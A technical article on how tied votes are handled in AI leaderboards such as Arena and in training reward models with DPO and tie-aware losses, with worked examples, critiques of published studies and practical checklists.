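About 70% of the votes were the first in their session. When LMArena also included the later votes, the scores of all the Gemini models fell and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose. Ties may not be the cause, since a Gemini model did better when the earlier answers also came from Gemini. But the ranking does depend on which votes in a conversation are counted.

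Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary chats with one model. It turns 10% of these chats into comparisons between two models sampled at random. Visitors can skip the vote, and Arena doesn't use the skips, so every vote from these chats has a winner.

A rating gap means something different when voters skip instead of recording ties. If a pair splits 45% for A, 40% ties and 15% for B in ordinary battles, counting ties as half votes gives A a score of 65% and a lead of 108 points. If everyone who would have recorded a tie skips instead, A wins 75% of the votes and leads by 191 points. Arena added corrections for two biases in these chats, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the earlier answers, but these don't account for the missing ties.

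Because the chats use randomly sampled models, the change should mostly widen the gaps between models and keep their order the same. It matters more for comparisons with models retired before the experiment began in March 2026, since those models have no such votes.

### One set of votes, two rankings

Suppose systems X and Y have each met a third system, Z, 200 times, and have never met each other. The figures are invented.

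| | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate, ties dropped | Win rate, ties as half votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| X against Z | 30 | 10 | 160 | 75% | 55% |
| Y against Z | 120 | 70 | 10 | 63% | 62.5% |

X ranks first if the team drops the ties, and Y ranks first if each tie counts as half a win. Neither lead is secure, since X's lead in log-odds is 1.4 times its standard error and Y's is 2.0 times.

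A model that gives ties their own probability might seem to be the way out. But the Davidson model with a single ν for all pairs gives nearly the same answer as half votes. In that model, the probability that A wins has exp(s_A) on top, and the probability of a tie has ν × exp((s_A + s_B)/2). Both have the same denominator, D. Taking logs and adding up all the votes gives

log-likelihood = Σ s_i × (wins_i + ½ ties_i) + (all ties) × ln ν − Σ n_ij × ln D_ij

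The first sum runs over systems and the last over pairs, and n_ij is the number of votes on a pair. The estimated strengths depend on the results only through each system's points (its wins plus half its ties) and the total number of ties, which sets ν. These totals are sufficient statistics, so two data sets with the same totals give the same estimates. X has 110 points, and would also have 110 if it had won 110 times, lost 90 times and never tied.

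If all the ranked systems meet the same opponents equally often, the system with more points always gets the higher strength. Y has the most points, 125, so it comes first. In the fit, ν = 1.57, X leads Z by 0.36, and Y leads Z by 0.91.

The model also fits very poorly. It predicts 87 ties for X and 83 for Y, when the actual numbers are 160 and 10 (chi-square about 230, with one degree of freedom). A Rao-Kupper model with one shared threshold also puts Y first, so the problem isn't limited to Davidson's model.

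With a separate ν for each pair, the Davidson model fits perfectly. The two values are 9.2 and 0.11, and the leads over Z become ln(30/10) = 1.10 for X and ln(120/70) = 0.54 for Y. X is now first, exactly as when the team drops the ties. (Separate Rao-Kupper thresholds also put X first, but only by 0.60 to 0.51.)

The order of X and Y therefore depends on whether the model uses one ν or two. If X and Y are compared directly, X should win about 64% of the decisive votes under the model with separate parameters, while Y should win about 64% under the model with a shared one. By the earlier sample-size rule, about 140 decisive votes between them would usually be enough to show which prediction is right, and collecting those votes would be a better use of money than further debate about the model.

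### Which ranking answers which question

A team that already uses Z and wants to replace it could ask several things:

| Question | X | Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| Of the voters with a preference, how many prefer the new system to Z? | 75% | 63% |
| What is the new system's net preference over Z? | +10% | +25% |
| How many of all voters prefer Z? | 5% | 35% |

Y is the better choice if the team wants the largest surplus of pleased users over displeased ones. Half votes measure the same surplus, since the score with half votes is 50% plus half the net preference. X is the better choice if avoiding complaints matters more, because only one voter in twenty preferred Z to X. A bank changing the assistant that answers its customers might well choose X despite its smaller net preference.

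A ranking computed without ties reflects only the votes where a rater saw a difference that mattered to them, however rare those votes are.

However, dropping ties has an advantage if the systems were tested on different prompts. Suppose a system wins 60% and loses 40% of the time on hard prompts, and always ties on easy ones. If each tie counts as half a win, the system scores 60% on hard prompts alone but 52% when 80% of its prompts are easy, so a ranking would place it lower only because its prompts were easier. With ties dropped, it scores 60% in both cases.

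Before choosing between X and Y, the team should find out whether X's 160 ties came from easier prompts than Y's. If they did, counting each tie as half a vote is unfair to X. If both systems answered the same prompts, the ties show that X really is very similar to Z.

Random matching reduces this problem on Arena, since on any given day every model should get a similar mix of prompts. But the mix changes over time, and LMArena found a substantial rise in hard prompts and coding. Models also come and go. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena removed many without telling their developers, which helped make the rankings unreliable. Arena now lists retired models publicly, but a model that retired when prompts were easier will still have more ties in its record, and giving rare pairs more weight doesn't change which prompts the model answered.

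### Giving each system its own tie parameter

A single tie parameter ν for all pairs is too rigid, but a large leaderboard will have too few votes to estimate a separate ν for every pair. A hundred systems form 4,950 pairs, and many of those will have few votes or none.

A compromise is to give each system one number, a, that describes how readily it ties:

ln ν_ij = a_i + a_j

That takes 100 numbers instead of 4,950. It is the log form of the √(ν_Aν_B) model that Butler and Whelan describe for chess players. In the example, the model can match both tie rates exactly, so it ranks X first. The estimates now depend on each system's total number of ties as well as its points, and X's many ties no longer move its estimate towards Z's.

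One number per system still can't describe everything. Two models from the same developer may tie with each other very often because they write similar answers, yet tie with other models at the usual rate. A factored tie model allows for such pairs by giving each system several numbers. In the Rao-Kupper version, the threshold for a pair is

η_ij = Σ_k (g_ik × φ_jk + g_jk × φ_ik)

The φ values are fixed in advance, and the fit estimates the g values. If there is only one term and φ is the same for all systems, each threshold is the sum of two numbers, one for each system in the pair. Further terms let particular groups of systems tie more or less often with each other. With five terms, a hundred systems need about 500 numbers.

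Adding parameters to a ranking model never worsens how well it fits the votes used to estimate it, so a team should compare ranking models on held-out votes. But better tie prediction on those votes doesn't prove that the new ranking is better. The model can estimate how often X ties, but not whether this is because X had easy prompts, wrote answers very similar to Z's or met voters who rarely pick a winner. These explanations have different consequences for X's rank.

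### Should draws move ratings at all?

Tang and colleagues tested the simpler idea of ignoring draws when updating ratings. They used three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 on 55 text models, 24,000 on 13 models that search the web, and 30,000 on 17 models that can read images. They tried it with four rating systems: Elo and Glicko-2 from chess, TrueSkill from Xbox games, and a version of Bradley-Terry that updates after each vote.

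The rating systems went through the votes in order of time. For each vote, they predicted the result from the current ratings, checked the prediction and then updated the ratings. They predicted a draw whenever the two models' chances of winning were close enough, with the cut-off chosen on the first 5% of votes. In one version, a draw moved the two models' ratings closer together, while in the other it left the ratings unchanged, though the systems still had to predict draws.

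| Rating system | Average relative gain in accuracy from ignoring draws |
|---|---:|
| Elo | 3.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 0.5% |

These gains are relative, and in absolute terms they are small. On the search votes, for example, Bradley-Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Still, it is surprising that discarding a third of the votes did not reduce accuracy. Tang and colleagues found that 18 of 23 comparisons were statistically significant, and that leaving out the same number of votes at random brought no gain.

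Ignoring draws spreads the ratings out, so the rating systems predict fewer draws. The researchers tested whether this alone explained the gain by trying many cut-offs for predicting a draw. At every cut-off, ignoring draws gave a better combination of accuracy on draws and accuracy on wins and losses.

They explain this by the higher rate of draws on very easy or very objective prompts. The most subjective prompts produced fewer draws, and most other levels of difficulty and subjectivity made no significant difference. The gap between the models' ratings mattered only in the 10% of votes with the widest gaps, where draws occurred at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate.

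That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the standard tie models also predict it. With the tie parameter from the running example, the Davidson model predicts that evenly matched systems tie 40% of the time and that systems splitting their decisive votes 75 to 25 tie 37% of the time, a ratio of 0.92. If the widest gaps on Arena are about that size, the data are consistent with a model in which draws depend on closeness. Tang and colleagues are right that a single draw is little evidence of whether two models are equal, but the flat pattern can't show that draws are unrelated to closeness.

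The difficulty and subjectivity ratings also came from one AI model, GPT-4.1. Most models may give the same answer to prompts that GPT-4.1 rates as easy, which would make the link between the ratings and draws partly circular. The analysis puts all draws in a single category, so it can't separate two good answers to an easy question from two bad answers to a hard one.

Prediction accuracy is a limited measure of a ranking. It counts only whether the most likely outcome came true, so correct predictions made with 51% and 99% confidence score the same. Ratings could also predict votes slightly better without changing the order of the models. The experiment also updated ratings one vote at a time, so a recent draw could undo rating changes from earlier votes. Arena fits all its votes together, so the gain may be smaller there. A team with its own votes can easily fit the ratings with and without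 ties and check whether the results differ in any important way.

### Ties in rankings by AI judges

Several 2026 leaderboards fit statistical models that allow ties to the verdicts of AI judges. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 15 AI models propose hypotheses from incomplete evidence in 988 cases, such as unexplained server errors. An AI judge compared each pair of answers in both orders on a five-level scale with a tie in the middle, and the researchers used a Davidson model to calculate ratings from the results.

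The ratings and the plain win rates put the top two systems in different orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a rating of 1,654.0 and won 71.3% of its comparisons, while Claude Opus 4.6 has a rating of 1,652.7 and won 71.4%. Ranking by win rate would also reverse the order of fourth to sixth place. The win rates of all entrants average 42%, so if they all took part equally often, about 16% of comparisons had no winner and lowered both systems' win rates. Ties may explain some of the differences in order, but the ratings also average six subject areas and give only partial credit for a slight preference. The gaps between the top two are so small that it is sensible to treat them as level.

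An AI judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no ranking of the systems can fit. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) also counts a similar contradiction, in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A doesn't tie with C. Its method rewords each prompt several times, has the judge compare all the systems on each wording, and discards the wordings that produce too many contradictions. It then fits a Bradley-Terry or Davidson model to the remaining comparisons.

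Discarding loops of wins, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, makes sense if they come from a careless judge. But a judge who only notices quality differences above some threshold can reasonably tie A with B and B with C while preferring A to C. A filter that treats this pattern as an error will tend to remove prompts on which the models are close, and those prompts decide the order of closely ranked models.

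The choice of method matters much less if every system attempts the same questions. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* compared 72 ranking methods on 20 models. Each model attempted 30 questions from each of four maths competitions, with 80 attempts per question. Two models tied on a question if both solved it or both failed. On each competition, between 19 and 34 of the methods ranked the models in exactly the same order as average accuracy did. The average rank correlation with that order was 0.93 to 0.95, where 1 means an identical order.

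Counting a tie as half a vote must rank these models in the same order as accuracy, because they all attempt the same questions. A model gets 1 for beating another on a question, ½ for a tie and 0 for losing, so each question it solves instead of failing adds exactly ½ to its score against every opponent. With one attempt per question instead of 80, even the best methods reached a correlation of only about 0.86, so the amount of data mattered more than the choice among most of the methods. The agreement between half votes and accuracy doesn't carry over to Arena, where public votes are less balanced because each pair of models is compared on different prompts.

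### How few votes can change a rank

Neighbours on a leaderboard can be so close that a handful of votes separates them. In the LMArena example, o3 leads the next model, a version of ChatGPT-4o, by 1.25 points. Suppose each has 10,000 votes, mostly against opponents of similar strength. Removing one win from a model with n such votes lowers its strength by about

(1/2) / (n/4) = 2/n

The 1/2 is the difference between the result of a win, 1, and the expected result between equally rated systems, 1/2. The n/4 is the information in n votes. With 10,000 votes, removing one win changes a system's score by 0.0002 in log-odds, or 0.035 points. Removing 36 of o3's wins, 0.36% of its votes, would close its gap with ChatGPT-4o. If all the removed wins were over ChatGPT-4o, 18 would be enough, because each removal would also raise ChatGPT-4o's score.

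First place is safer in this example. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads its preview version by 26 points, and under the same assumptions, closing that gap would require removing about 750 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's wins. But removing roughly 130 of the preview's losses would also close it, because the preview's rating has six times the variance of o3's, which suggests it has about a sixth as many votes. A new model with few votes can take or lose a top place much more easily than an established one.

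These are the most damaging votes someone could choose to remove. Removing 36 votes at random would change almost nothing. Confidence intervals describe that kind of random variation, while the count of damaging votes shows how small a group of unusual voters could decide the order. Arena's filter for anomalous voters is a partial defence, because it can't catch people who vote sincerely but want something unusual.

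How ties are counted can matter more than any of this. In the example with X, Y and Z, changing the value given to 170 ties reverses the order without removing any votes.

### Checks before trusting a rank

1. Find out where the verdicts come from. Since July 2026, Arena's *Product Changelog* has listed AutoEvals, which rank models with reward models trained on earlier votes. These scores predict human votes and shouldn't be read as new ones.
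2. Fit the ranking three times, with ties dropped, with ties as half votes, and with "both are bad" treated separately. If two systems change places, publish their wins, losses and ties instead of insisting on one order.
3. Compare each system's tie rate with the rate the model predicts. A miss like 160 ties against a predicted 87 means that one tie parameter isn't enough.
4. Check that the systems answered similar prompts, in the same period, and at the same point in a conversation. If they didn't, compare them within each type of prompt.
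5. Look at the direct votes between the two systems in question. If the overall ranking puts X above Y but Y wins most of their meetings, other opponents are deciding the order.
6. Calculate the confidence interval for the difference between the two ratings, and resample whole voters when their identities are available, because one busy voter can contribute many votes.
7. Count how many votes it would take to swap the two. If the answer is 18 out of 10,000, treat the systems as level and choose between them on price or speed.

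## Training reward models on tied pairs

A developer who has tied pairs can drop them, make up a winner or use a loss that accepts ties. Christiano and colleagues (2017) used such a loss, giving each of two equally good clips half a vote. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) still labels an equal preference 0.5 in its description of the standard method.

Developers of large language models have often dropped ties instead. Chen and colleagues report that the Llama 3 team ran DPO only on pairs in which the chosen response was "better" or "significantly better", and discarded pairs of similar responses. The Qwen2 team avoided close pairs by sampling several responses to each prompt and pairing the one a reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. Both methods give DPO pairs with a clear winner, but the Llama 3 method discards judgments the developer has already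 paid for.

### What each loss does to a tied pair

Training moves the difference between two outputs' scores, d = s_A − s_B, in whichever direction lowers the loss. If the developer drops a tied pair, the loss has no direct effect on that pair's d. If the developer makes up a winner instead, the usual loss keeps pushing d in that winner's favour.

With a target of one half, the loss on a tie is

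−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

This is lowest at d = 0. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson losses are the negative logs of the probabilities in those models. With η = ln θ, the Rao-Kupper losses are

tie: −log σ(d − η) − log σ(−d − η) − log(θ² − 1)

win for A: −log σ(d − η)

and the Davidson losses are

tie: log(exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν) − log ν

win for A: log(exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν) − d/2

On a tie, both losses are also lowest at d = 0. The table gives the slope of each loss, which measures how hard it pushes on d. It uses θ = 3 and ν = 2 so that two equally strong outputs tie half the time in both models.

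| Treatment of the tie | Push at d = 0 | Push at d = 1 | Push at d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | None | None | None |
| Recorded as a win for A | 0.50 up | 0.27 up | 0.05 up |
| Target of one half | None | 0.23 down | 0.45 down |
| Davidson, ν = 2 | None | 0.12 down | 0.32 down |
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 3 | None | 0.37 down | 0.85 down |

The Rao-Kupper loss pulls the rewards of tied outputs together most strongly. It also pushes the rewards of winning and losing outputs apart more strongly than Bradley-Terry does, because it treats a win as a perceived difference large enough to exceed the tie threshold. When the two rewards are equal (d = 0), the gradient for a win has magnitude 0.75 under Rao-Kupper and 0.50 under Bradley-Terry.

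Edwards's result about half wins implies that the Davidson loss with ν = 2 equals twice the half-target loss at d/2, apart from a constant. Both losses therefore rank outputs the same way, but the Davidson scores are spread twice as widely.

When several raters judge a pair, the developer can add up the losses for their individual votes. Under the half target or Davidson, four ties then pull d towards zero as hard as a 2–2 split does. Under Rao-Kupper, one tie pulls as hard as one win for A plus one win for B, so four ties pull twice as hard as a 2–2 split. A panel with one vote for A, one for B and one tie also pulls d towards zero under all three losses, and none of them can represent the disagreement among raters.

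### Whether forced choice shrinks score differences

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, argue that ignoring ties makes a reward model underestimate how much better one output is. They assume that raters follow the Rao-Kupper model, and that raters who would have recorded a tie toss a coin when they have to choose. A Bradley-Terry model trained on those forced choices then learns

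learned d = d + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²) exp(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ exp(−d))]

where d is the true difference. Take θ = 5 and d = 1. Raters would choose A 35.2% of the time, B 6.9% of the time and record a tie 57.9% of the time. Coin tosses give half of the ties to A, which raises its share to 64.2%. The log-odds of 64.2% are 0.58, so the model learns a difference of 0.58 instead of 1.

The added term always has the opposite sign to d, and its size never exceeds log((1 + θ²)/2θ), or 0.96 when θ = 5. It shrinks differences, but the better output still gets the higher score.

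The formula is exact only if each output is compared with just one other. Suppose outputs A, B and C are spaced one unit apart, in that order. The formula gives a difference of 0.58 between A and B, 0.58 between B and C, and 1.30 between A and C. A reward model gives each output a single score, so its difference between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, which is 1.16 here. No set of scores can therefore match all three differences.

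Shrinkage may also matter less in practice than the formula suggests. Developers who train an AI system against a reward model tune the strength of a penalty that keeps the system close to its starting point. With θ = 5, differences between 0 and 1 shrink by 42 to 44%, and cutting the penalty by the same proportion would undo nearly all of this shrinkage. Larger differences shrink by less (3 becomes 2.15), so some distortion would remain.

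The argument assumes that raters settle ties by tossing a coin. If raters who have to choose instead pick A whenever it seems even slightly better, the threshold has no effect, A wins with probability σ(d), and the Rao-Kupper model reduces to Bradley-Terry. In the example, A gets 73.1% of forced choices, and the reward model learns the correct difference of 1. Correcting for a coin-toss bias in this case would wrongly increase the difference to 1.61.

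Taste tests suggest the truth lies between the two assumptions. A developer can check this by offering the no-preference option to only one of two groups, as described earlier. In this example, 500 raters per group would usually be enough to tell 64% from 73%.

### Experiments with ties labelled by AI models

Liu, Ge and Zhu first tested their argument on simulated data that met their assumptions exactly. The model trained with the Rao-Kupper loss estimated score differences with an average error only 0.02 to 0.04 smaller than the Bradley-Terry model's.

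They then tried to correct the bias in HH-RLHF, a data set from Anthropic with more than 160,000 comparisons and no ties. A very small language model's accuracy on test pairs rose from 53.3% with ordinary DPO to 60.4% with the correction at θ = 5. With the larger Pythia-2.8B, two AI judges preferred responses from the corrected version in 55.8% and 53.7% of the comparisons where they named a winner.

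These gains are weak evidence that the bias matters. Accuracy depends only on which output scores higher, and the bias never changes that. All four accuracies from the small model are also multiples of 1/240, which suggests a test set of about 240 pairs and a margin of error of around six points.

The published method also appears to apply the correction backwards. To learn a difference of 1 from raters who toss coins on ties, the loss has to treat a score difference of 1 as predicting that A wins 64% of forced choices. The method instead treats a score difference of 0.58 as predicting 73%. If raters chose A 64% of the time, the model would learn a difference of 0.33, which is further from the true value of 1 than the 0.58 it would learn without the correction.

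The last experiment used actual tie labels from two AI models, Llama3-70b and Qwen2-72b, which labeled each pair in HH-RLHF by whether the two responses were equally good. Llama labeled 847 pairs as ties (about 0.5% of the data) and Qwen labeled 3,553 (about 2%). Both figures are far below the share of ties on Arena.

The full data set had so few ties that the choice of loss would have made little difference, so the researchers built smaller training sets with varying shares of ties. They compared DPO using the Rao-Kupper tie loss with ordinary DPO, which kept the original winner of each tied pair. The tie loss did better as the share of ties rose, and best when every pair was a tie.

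DPO's starting point explains that result. Every score difference starts at zero, where the tie loss is already at its minimum, so training on ties alone should leave the model as it was. Ordinary DPO, meanwhile, keeps learning from winners that are close to arbitrary. The comparison therefore shows that the starting model beats one trained on near-random labels. This is a good reason not to make up winners for ties, but it doesn't show that a model learns anything from them.

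Liu, Ge and Zhu name the lack of ties from human raters as the main limitation of their work.

### DPO with clear and tied pairs together

Chen and colleagues mixed the two kinds of pair, which is closer to what a developer would do. They made the ties themselves. For translation, a language model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and the automatic metric BLEURT scored them against a reference translation. The translations with the highest and lowest scores became the clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores became the tied pair. This gave roughly 16,000 clear and tied pairs for Chinese to English and 800 for French to English.

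For summaries of Reddit posts, they used existing human comparisons, which had no ties. They trained a model on all of them with DPO and then, for each post, relabelled the pair with the smallest score difference as a tie. This turned about 14,000 pairs, or 15%, into ties.

They compared four ways of training:

1. Ordinary DPO on the clear pairs only.
2. Ordinary DPO on all pairs, with the slightly better output as the winner of each tied pair.
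3. DPO with the Rao-Kupper loss on all pairs, with θ = 3.
4. DPO with the Davidson loss on all pairs, with ν = 2.

For each method, they measured quality and how far the trained model's output probabilities were from the starting model's (the KL divergence). Adding tied pairs to the data made ordinary DPO worse at nearly every distance from the starting model, but it did not harm training with the tie losses. In both translation and summarization, the two tie losses reached about the same quality as DPO trained on clear pairs, while staying closer to the starting model.

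Ties have this effect because of what they imply for the ideal DPO model. If a share p of raters prefer A to B, the ideal model satisfies

P(A)/P(B) = P₀(A)/P₀(B) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

where P is the probability that the trained model gives an output, P₀ is the starting model's, and β sets how strongly training penalises change. For a tie, p is one half and the last factor is 1, so the model should keep the two outputs' relative probabilities as they were. Half of the translation pairs were ties, and the effect was stronger there than in summarization.

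Training on imperfect preferences can damage abilities that the preferences don't cover, so it is useful to keep the model close to the starting model. A developer can also do this by raising β, but using ties gave higher quality at the same distance from the starting model.

The Davidson results are also evidence for giving ties a target of one half, although the researchers didn't test it under that name. With ν = 2, their Davidson loss is the same as the DPO loss with that target and half the β, except that it is twice as large, a difference that modern optimizers largely cancel. A developer can therefore probably get the same benefit by labelling ties 0.5 and trying several values of β.

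All of these ties come from pairs with nearly equal scores, and the two closest of 32 translations may be almost the same sentence. The results may not apply to pairs that raters find hard to compare because the answers differ so much, such as the kind answer and the thorough answer about Parkinson's disease.

*RENEW* directly compares dropping ties with labelling them 0.5. Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models to predict what happens next in simple puzzles, using preferences between pairs of predictions. A program supplied the preferences and recorded a tie when both predictions had exactly the same error. The researchers tried both treatments of ties with two training methods on three puzzles, using 10,000 labels each time.

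Including ties had small and inconsistent effects. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it cut the error of the simpler method from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised the error of RENEW, the researchers' own method, from 0.078 to 0.085. Most of the differences were within the margin of error. The experiments did not use reward models or human labels, but the results are a reason not to expect much from including or excluding ties.

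### Losses for graded answers

Afsharrad and colleagues compared several losses for graded answers. In these formulas, d is the preferred output's lead:

| Method | Loss | Values set by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | −log σ(d − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaled loss | −m log σ(d) | m = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label | −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |
| Learned thresholds | −log[σ(upper − d) − σ(lower − d)] | None |

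The values are listed from the strongest grade to the weakest. With a fixed margin or a scaled loss, the loss keeps pushing the scores apart even for the weakest grade, and pushes harder for stronger ones. With soft labels, it stops widening the score gap at 2.94 for a label of 0.95 and at 0.62 for a label of 0.65.

The learned-threshold method is ordered regression that learns the cut-offs on either side of each grade ("lower" and "upper" in the formula) together with the scores. If a rater said "slightly better" but d is in the range for "significantly better", the loss pulls d back down. For "about equal", the range runs from −ζ to ζ, and the loss is the Rao-Kupper tie loss with η = ζ.

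A loss with a fixed margin has no natural form for a tied pair, because it requires one response to be the winner. If a scaled loss gives the tie a weight of zero, the pair has no effect on training. A soft label of 0.5 keeps the pair and sets the target probability that either response is preferred to one half.

Learned thresholds and scores can grow without limit if the model puts every training pair in the correct interval, because doubling them all then always lowers the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty on the squared thresholds.

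The experiments used three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained as reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, whose preference scale runs from −3 to 3. The resulting reward models were tested on the RewardBench and RM-Bench benchmarks. The table averages the six results for each method.

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled loss | 76.8% | 62.0% |
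| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Learned thresholds, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Learned thresholds, asymmetric | 75.1% | 60.1% |
| All-threshold loss | 75.3% | 60.7% |

Symmetric thresholds treat "A is slightly better" and "B is slightly better" as mirror images. They had the best average score and came first in seven of the 12 combinations of model, training set and benchmark. But their average lead over the next best method was only one to two points, and the methods' scores often differed by more than that within a single combination. For example, with Zephyr-7B trained on HelpSteer2, soft labels scored 80.7% on RewardBench and symmetric thresholds scored 76.8%.

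The all-threshold loss adds a penalty for every boundary that d is on the wrong side of. Its published formula puts "slightly better" in the same interval as a tie when the first output is preferred. If the code does the same, this could explain some of the loss's weaker results.

The model with symmetric thresholds also predicted the grades themselves better. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time, compared with about 85% on validation data. The researchers also fitted thresholds to the scores of three models already trained with the other losses. The best of these came within one level 48.7% of the time. This was a weak baseline, though, because two of the three predicted the exact grade less often than the 14% expected from choosing among the seven grades at random.

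Symmetric thresholds cut the number of errors on RewardBench to 282, from 433 with plain Bradley-Terry. The average score difference on the remaining errors fell from 3.83 to 0.50, which the researchers present as a sign that the model makes its mistakes on close calls. Part of that fall may reflect a difference in scale, because Bradley-Terry scores can spread out without limit, while the penalty on the thresholds keeps the other model's scores small. Dividing each model's average by its typical score difference on correctly ranked pairs would give a fairer comparison.

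The method also tolerated raters who use the labels differently. When the researchers shifted every label by one level, RewardBench scores stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. The benchmark results don't separate out pairs that raters called equal, so they don't show how much the ties contributed.

### Ties from human raters

The largest study with ties from people is about video. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, hired professional raters to compare 182,000 pairs of AI-generated videos. For each pair, the raters recorded a win or a tie on visual quality, quality of motion, and how well the video matched the prompt. The researchers then trained one reward model with Bradley-Terry and another with the Rao-Kupper loss, with θ set to 5 by hand. (Their published formula for a win by A has θ on the wrong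 term, so anyone who wants to use the loss should take it from another source.)

On held-out pairs, the Bradley-Terry model gave many ties a large score difference, as if one video had clearly won. The Rao-Kupper model gave most ties a difference near zero and still gave decisive pairs large differences. So a reward model trained with a tie loss can learn from the ties that people record. The comparison doesn't show whether training a video generator on these scores improves it.

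The researchers also built a test set of 26,500 pairs with human ties. They count a reward model's prediction as a tie when its two scores differ by less than a cut-off, which they set to maximize that model's accuracy.

| Aspect | Random scores, ties included | Reward model, ties included | Reward model, ties excluded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Visual quality | 47.4% | 59.7% | 75.7% |
| Quality of motion | 59.1% | 66.0% | 74.7% |
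| Match to prompt | 37.3% | 53.8% | 72.2% |

Random scores can reach 59.1% on motion only by calling nearly every pair a tie, so about 59% of those judgments must have been ties. The trained model scores only seven points higher. The 74.7% alone makes it look much better at judging motion than it is.

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens after a video generator trains on a reward model's scores. Raters judged each video separately as a pass or a fail, and the researchers then formed the pairs. A pass paired with a fail counted as a win for the pass, and two passes counted as a tie with a target of one half. The researchers left out pairs of two fails because one failed video may be much worse than another.

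Adding the ties barely changed the reward model's accuracy, which went from 77.6% to 78.3%. But the video generator trained on it improved more. Its score for realistic human figures on the VBench2 benchmark rose from 0.869 to 0.900, and its motion score from 0.17 to 0.33. (The motion score comes from the reward model by Liu and colleagues, so no person judged these improvements.)

Lian and colleagues attribute the gain to the way ties affect the scores of passing videos. A loss that uses only wins doesn't limit how far apart two passing videos can score. If some of them share an irrelevant feature, such as a particular camera angle, the reward model may score them far above the rest, and the generator will learn to produce that feature. Training on ties between passing videos brings their scores closer together.

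Too much flattening is harmful, though. Adding a loss that trained the reward model to classify each video as a pass or a fail hardly changed its accuracy, but the gap between passes and fails shrank by a fifth and the generator's motion score fell to 0.12. In both experiments, accuracy on pairs didn't predict a reward model's usefulness.

These ties are not quite the same as ties that raters record. Two videos can both pass even though everyone prefers one of them, and labelling that pair a tie discards the preference. Using such ties makes sense if the developer mainly wants to remove failures, such as people with six fingers, but less sense if the aim is to make good outputs better. Leaving out pairs of fails also makes sense for "both are bad" votes on text, because a target of one half could teach the reward model that a slightly wrong answer and a dangerous one are equally bad.

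*Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also trains a video reward model with a tie loss. Five professional raters scored each video from 1 to 3 on three aspects, and the researchers called two videos tied if their weighted totals differed by at most one point. On the test set by Liu and colleagues, their model reached 72.2% with ties included and 86.6% with ties excluded, while the earlier model reached 61.3% and 73.6%.

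This improvement shouldn't be credited to the tie loss, because both models used one with θ = 5, and the newer model also had a larger base model and different training data. The overall training objective that Cheng and colleagues print has no tie term, so it isn't clear how much the ties contributed.

### Testing whether equally good answers get similar scores

Most reward-model benchmarks measure only whether the better answer scores higher, so a model can do well on them and still give two equally good answers very different scores. The ties subset of RewardBench 2 (2025) tests for this with questions that have many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, with only small differences among the correct ones.

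A developer can run a similar test on its own data by comparing the spread of score differences on tied pairs with the average difference on clear pairs. The spread alone can mislead because shrinking every score reduces it without improving the model. Chen and colleagues report both figures for translation, and the table shows them for β = 0.1.

| Training | Average difference, clear pairs | Standard deviation, tied pairs | Ratio |
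|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 | 1.6 |
| DPO, made-up winners for ties | 2.4 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| DPO with Rao-Kupper loss | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| DPO with Davidson loss | 4.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The model trained only on clear pairs often left a larger score gap between tied translations than between those in a typical clear pair. Making up winners for the ties reduced this gap, but only because it shrank the gaps for all pairs. The two tie losses brought the scores of tied translations much closer together relative to those of clear pairs.

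When Chen and colleagues used the Rao-Kupper model to classify held-out pairs, training with its loss raised the share of ties recognised from 33.1% to 71.7% but lowered the share of clear pairs classified correctly from 87.1% to 74.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 60.1% to 73.1% because half of the test pairs were ties. If only 10% had been ties, the same rates would have given an overall accuracy of 81.7% for the model trained on clear pairs and 74.2% for the one trained with ties. Developers should therefore test on data with a realistic share of ties.

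### Choosing a loss

No experiment has yet compared all these losses on the same human ties in text. Making up winners for ties has the clearest evidence against it, and the differences among the other treatments are mostly small. So it makes sense to start with the simplest option and add complexity only if it helps:

1. Separate the ties by cause. Drop pairs that raters couldn't compare and ties from raters who weren't paying attention. Keep "both are bad" votes out of the tie loss, and use them to find prompts that need better answers.
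2. Train one reward model without the remaining ties and another with a target of one half. The half target needs no tie parameter and works with any software that accepts soft labels. With DPO, try several values of β for each version, because ties also change how far the model moves.
3. If ties are common, try a Rao-Kupper or Davidson loss as well. Set its parameter from the data instead of copying θ = 5, which assumes that equally good outputs tie 67% of the time. If they tie a share t of the time, θ is (1 + t)/(1 − t) and ν is 2t/(1 − t). A share of 40% gives θ = 2.33 and ν = 1.33.
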